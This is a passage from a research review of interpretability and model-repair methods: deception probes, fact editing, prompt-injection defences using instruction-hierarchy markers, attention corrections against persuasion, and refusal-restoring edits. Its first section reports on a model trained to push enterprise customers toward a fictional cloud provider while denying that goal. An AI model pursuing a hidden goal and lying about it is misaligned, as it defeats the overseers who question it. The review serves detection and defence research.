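A single deception probe may not cover every case. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) found that different kinds of deception need different probes, and recommends targeted probes or combinations of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested five linear probes, and each scored lies lower than honest replies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The below-chance probes in the studies of lying and medical hints were reversed in a similar way. When a probe is reversed, an alarm based on high scores would miss most of the lies.

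What a model represents as true can also depend on the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, a developer who questions the model in only one setting could miss a lie that the same probe would catch in another.

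## What each pattern implies for intervention

Experiments give little support to the assumption that researchers should repair a model at the layer where the conflict resolves in favour of answering "hydrogen". A component can carry a decision without being the best place to change it, and a repair there can damage other behaviour.

### Whether location predicts where a repair works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as which country a university is in. To locate each fact, they added noise to the tokens that name the subject and then restored the MLP outputs a few layers at a time, watching for the correct answer to return. They also edited the weights of single MLP layers to make the model give a new, false answer, and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

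$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.10 to 0.91, the score is 0.9.

The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Also accounting for where the fact seemed to be stored raised that only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the editing method's default, edits worked slightly worse on facts that seemed to be stored there (a correlation of −0.13).

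This is partly because the edits nearly always worked. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and location added at most 3.2 percentage points.

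The paper's explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Location was more useful for choosing which token to edit, because edits at the last token of the subject's name work better on average than edits elsewhere. The study covers only short factual prompts in models with up to 6 billion parameters.

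*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) compared the best edits found for attention heads that seemed to control truthfulness with the best edits found for 16 randomly chosen heads. Editing the random heads often worked just as well, so a successful edit does not confirm that researchers have found the heads that control a behavior.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied a different error, where a model writes a minus sign instead of a plus, or the reverse, partway through a calculation. Using the logit lens on five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, they usually found the choice of sign in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most to the sign.

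| Model | Errors located in the last quarter, determinants | Wrong minus signs changed, determinants | Wrong minus signs changed, integrals | Correct minus signs broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% | 95% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% | 63% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% | 1% |

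Phi-4 had the most consistently late choices and was the hardest to change, as the researchers had predicted before scoring the final data. About 15 of its late layers push towards the same sign. On determinants, the chosen sign typically leads by 17.8 logits, and removing the contributions of the top 15 layers reduced that lead by only 1.34 logits.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers which always push towards minus are easier to correct than layers which amplify whichever sign is ahead. Their results don't fit this well. Llama is their clearest example of amplification and Qwen their clearest example of a fixed push, yet Llama changed more often. The size of the lead and the number of layers contributing to it explain Phi-4 better. It is also possible that Phi-4 determines the sign earlier, before the logit lens can show it.

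The last column shows that the intervention also broke 95% of correct minus signs in Llama, so it removed minus signs in general rather than only the wrong ones. A fix for sycophancy could similarly make a model disagree with users who are right.

Trying an intervention seems to predict its effects better than locating the behaviour does. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that location predicted the effects of steering only weakly, whereas the response to weak steering predicted the response to stronger steering well. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used corrections of AI agents' mistakes to compare ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning restricted to localised components, across five model families. It calls localised editing "neither miracle nor mirage". In a Qwen model, restricted fine-tuning updated 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left slightly more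 for an overseer to correct, but did less damage to behaviour that had needed no correction.

### Marking priority at the input and at every layer

For conflicts between instructions, a developer can intervene before any layer runs, by telling the model where each token came from. Chat formats already place special tokens between the system prompt and the user's message. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that such a signal can fade in a long prompt because only a few tokens carry it. They instead add a learned marker to every token:

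$$e_i = E_{\text{token}}[x_i] + E_{\text{source}}[k_i]$$

The first term is the usual vector for token $x_i$. The second is a marker that depends only on whether the token belongs to the system prompt, the user's message, outside data or the model's reply. Fine-tuning on conflicting instructions then teaches the model to use the marker. On two benchmarks, this raised the average share of attacks the model resisted by up to 15.75% and 18.68%. General instruction-following stayed the same or improved, by up to 4.1%.

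Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a separate learned marker at every layer and once more before the output. In Llama-3.1-8B this takes about 400,000 extra parameters, or 0.005% of the total. They compared this method with separator tokens and with the input marker, training the models for all three in the same ways, either on examples of good replies (supervised) or to prefer a good reply to one that obeyed the injected instruction (preference). The table shows how often a prompt injection succeeded when the attacker could use the model's internals to optimise its text.

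| Model and training | Separator tokens | Marker at input | Marker at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, preference | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

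Kariyappa and Suh report that putting the marker at every layer cut successful attacks by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with the next best method, though the figures in the last row of their table give a factor of only 1.4. All three methods stopped almost all simple handwritten attacks. The main drawback was a 4.2% loss in general response quality in Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training. All the robustness figures in the table come from single-turn prompts with the same injected instruction, which was to print one particular word.

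The result suggests that later layers benefit from a fresh signal about priority, but it doesn't show which layers need one. Markers at every layer are present wherever the model resolves the conflict, and they also add trainable parameters. Testing markers in only the first half of the network would be more informative, because if they worked equally well, the later markers would be unnecessary.

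### Correcting where heads attend

Sun and colleagues tested a much narrower repair for persuasion. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small correction to the keys of the decision heads, the vectors that determine how much attention each earlier token receives:

$$k_j = W_K r_j + B A^\top r_j$$

The matrix $A$ extracts two features from the vector $r_j$, and $B$ turns them into an adjustment to the key. The correction is rank-2 because it can use only those two features. Training rewarded attention to the correct option over the one the passage supported, while a second objective kept answers to plain questions close to the original. For choosing between web pages, Sun and colleagues trained a separate correction to stop the model from favouring a page with an injected instruction.

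| Model | Accuracy under persuasion, before | Accuracy under persuasion, after | Plain answers kept | Ordinary web-page choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7% | 75.1% | 95.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.6% | 79.9% | 95.7% | 82.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.8% | 90.1% | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4% | 75.1% | 95.2% | 79.1% |

Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12.30 to 41.27 percentage points. The same training on random heads in the same layers had almost no effect, so the choice of heads mattered here. The finding that random heads can control truthfulness probably came from less restricted edits. Many heads can influence an answer if an edit can change their output freely, but this correction changes only where a head attends.

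The correction also worked on kinds of persuasion left out of its training. When the training excluded one kind of appeal (to credibility, emotion or logic), accuracy on that kind still rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points.

The side effects are less certain than they appear in the table. The figures for plain answers represent one or two changed answers among 28 to 47 test questions per model. On web pages, the correction made models select the injected page less often, by 29 to 47 points, but also changed 18% to 32% of ordinary choices. This rate is higher than for plain answers partly because the researchers required a correction to keep 90% of plain answers in validation but only 75% of ordinary web-page choices.

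A bigger concern is that the same heads help a model revise its answer when new information justifies it. Plain questions contain no such information, so preserving the answers to them does not show that the corrected model would still follow a correct passage. The correction also applies only at the last prompt token, which is enough for a single-letter answer but might not be for a longer one.

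### Boosting attention to instructions

Researchers can also change attention without first finding the important heads. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) add a constant $B$ to the attention score of every instruction token, in every head and layer. This multiplies those tokens' weights by $e^B$ before softmax rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If an instruction receives 20% of a head's attention and $e^B$ is 5, its share rises to 1.0/(1.0 + 0.8), or about 56%.

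The researchers derive the benefit and the cost from a simplified model in which instructions and other text both supply rules. If $m$ rules from the instruction and $k$ competing rules apply, the competing side must become stronger by this factor to override the instruction:

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and $e^B = 5$, the factor is 2, and the weight on each competing rule falls by half. The competing rules may include details of the question that the language model needs, so too large a boost makes it follow the instruction and ignore the question.

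In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, boosting raised success at adopting a requested persona from 86.0% to 92.5%, and at expressing a requested emotion from 69.3% to 88.0%. Question answering stayed at 62.5%. The best method that added vectors to middle layers reached only 58.5% on personas and 52.7% on emotions. Adding vectors at high strength also made the text repetitive.

Another attention method, SpotLight, guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. It reached 92.7% on emotions, but at a high setting, the model expressed sadness without answering when asked how it would define art. A constant boost avoided this failure over the range Guardieiro and colleagues tested.

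These tasks mostly involve following one clear instruction, so they provide little evidence about real conflicts. Boosting also requires the developer to know which tokens should get more attention. That is easy for a system prompt but harder when a user's question and mistaken opinion appear in the same message.

### Adjusting late layers

A developer who wants Sarvam-30B to refuse harmful requests as reliably in Hindi as in English could strengthen the last-layer experts that push towards refusal or weaken the attention that opposes them. Kompella and Mahajan tried both and measured the damage to ordinary text with perplexity:

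$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and lower is better. Sarvam-30B had a perplexity of about 15 before any change, which means it was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

| Change in layer 18 | Accepted harmful requests now refused | Perplexity, relative to original |
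|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention output cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Expert output doubled | 50% | 2.16 |
| Output of the expert used for every token tripled | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edits to eight selected heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Four selected heads removed | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output raised perplexity only to about 16, and the model refused just 1 of 35 harmless requests. Doubling the experts' output raised perplexity to about 32. The 50% in that row comes from only six requests, and the replies were degraded rather than clear refusals. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that weakening the opposition to refusal has fewer side effects than strengthening the push towards it.

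The size of the cut still matters, since reducing attention to a quarter did more damage and restored fewer refusals. Editing individual heads did not help, though many of the resulting replies reached the length limit before the model refused or complied. The prompts also differed between rows, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

The perplexity test could also miss some damage because it used text from English Wikipedia, while the safety gap concerns Indian languages. A model could keep its English fluency and still become worse at reasoning in Tamil.

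Intervening earlier is a serious alternative. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 for every token restored 65% of refusals, but the researchers did not measure its effect on perplexity. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, weakening the opposing attention again had almost no effect on perplexity, while strengthening the experts raised refusals by 24 points, to 59%, before the text broke down. The effect of a late repair on text quality therefore has to be measured for each model.

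### Editing weights at both ends of the network

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, make a permanent change to the weights, so the model needs no extra processing when it runs. They first rank the MLP output channels by how much they distinguish the continuation of a refusal from that of a compliant reply. They then fine-tune two copies of the model in opposite directions, changing only the top 15% or 20% of these channels, and add the difference to the original:

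$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta^{+}$ for the copy trained to refuse, $\theta^{-}$ for the other copy, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the edit. The edit changes less than 5% of the model's parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the selected channels cluster in layers 1 to 6 and in the last layer, 31.

The table compares this edit with two controls, one that could change all the MLP output channels and one that changed only the lowest-ranked ones. Each cell gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, followed by the rate for harmless ones.

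| Category | Original | Selected channels | All channels | Lowest-ranked channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2% / 1.2% | 83.6% / 2.6% | 86.0% / 15.4% | 65.0% / 1.2% |
| Hate | 61.8% / 1.4% | 83.6% / 1.0% | 79.6% / 0.8% | 74.6% / 1.0% |
| Health advice | 12.2% / 1.2% | 51.4% / 10.8% | 49.2% / 13.8% | 19.0% / 0.8% |
| Legal advice | 4.4% / 1.2% | 42.6% / 6.2% | 46.8% / 7.6% | 18.8% / 1.6% |
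| Sexual content | 8.4% / 1.2% | 63.8% / 7.2% | 63.6% / 3.8% | 46.2% / 1.8% |

Choosing the channels prevented many unnecessary refusals for crime but caused more of them for sexual content. The selected channels raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 20 points more than the lowest-ranked ones, so the ranking is informative. Yet even the lowest-ranked channels produced more than half of the improvement for crime. Many parts of the network can apparently learn to support refusal, just as many layers can store a fact.

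The clusters in Llama's first six layers and its last also do not show that those layers determine whether it refuses. Kasliwal and colleagues ranked the channels by comparing runs in which the harmful request was followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant reply. Early layers may rank highly because they process those words, and the last layer because it produces the next word. The method also could not select attention heads.

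Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, but the edit for sexual content lowered instruction-following from 73.9% to 65.4%. The channels selected for different categories also overlapped heavily, and the crime edit made the model refuse more harmful requests of other kinds. Those extra refusals may be welcome, but they mean the edit is less specific than its name suggests. All the results come from one training run per setting.

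### What an engineer should do under each view

If late layers settle a conflict, a repair near the output can work, and the results from Sarvam-30B favour weakening a component that pushes toward the wrong answer. The repair will fail if many layers support the wrong answer by a wide margin, as in Phi-4's sign errors. It may also fail if the late layers only write out a choice made earlier. Raising the score of "D", the option for helium, could then make the model answer "D" and go on to explain why the answer is hydrogen.

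If attention resolves the conflict, correcting a few heads can be effective with little compute, provided that the pressure affects the answer through those heads. Sun and colleagues trained their correction on persuasive passages placed before the options. A bare opinion stated after the options affects the answer more directly, through the opinion heads, and a user's doubt involves some other heads. A correction for persuasive passages may therefore not work against opinions or doubt, and no study has tested one correction on all three.

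Such a correction also needs a way to distinguish bad influence from good. Priority markers make this possible for instructions, because the developer knows which text came from the system prompt. They can't do the same for a user's factual claims, because the same user may be right about one question and wrong about the next.

If many components contribute to the decision, changing one head will usually do little, especially when self-repair compensates for it. But a single change can still work if many later components read the same signal, which is probably why Sarvam-30B responded well to a push at one early layer. Without a shared signal, the developer needs a broader change, such as a marker at every layer or a weight edit, and has to check more of the model's other behaviour for damage.

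Under any of the views, a developer can try weak versions of a repair at several depths before choosing one. The trials should include cases where the user is right and cases where new evidence should change the model's answer. Each instruction conflict should also be tested with the two instructions swapped, since steering can favour a format such as plain text rather than the system prompt. If the model reasons before it answers, the trials should run to the end of the reply, because a repair that changes the next token may not last through the reasoning.
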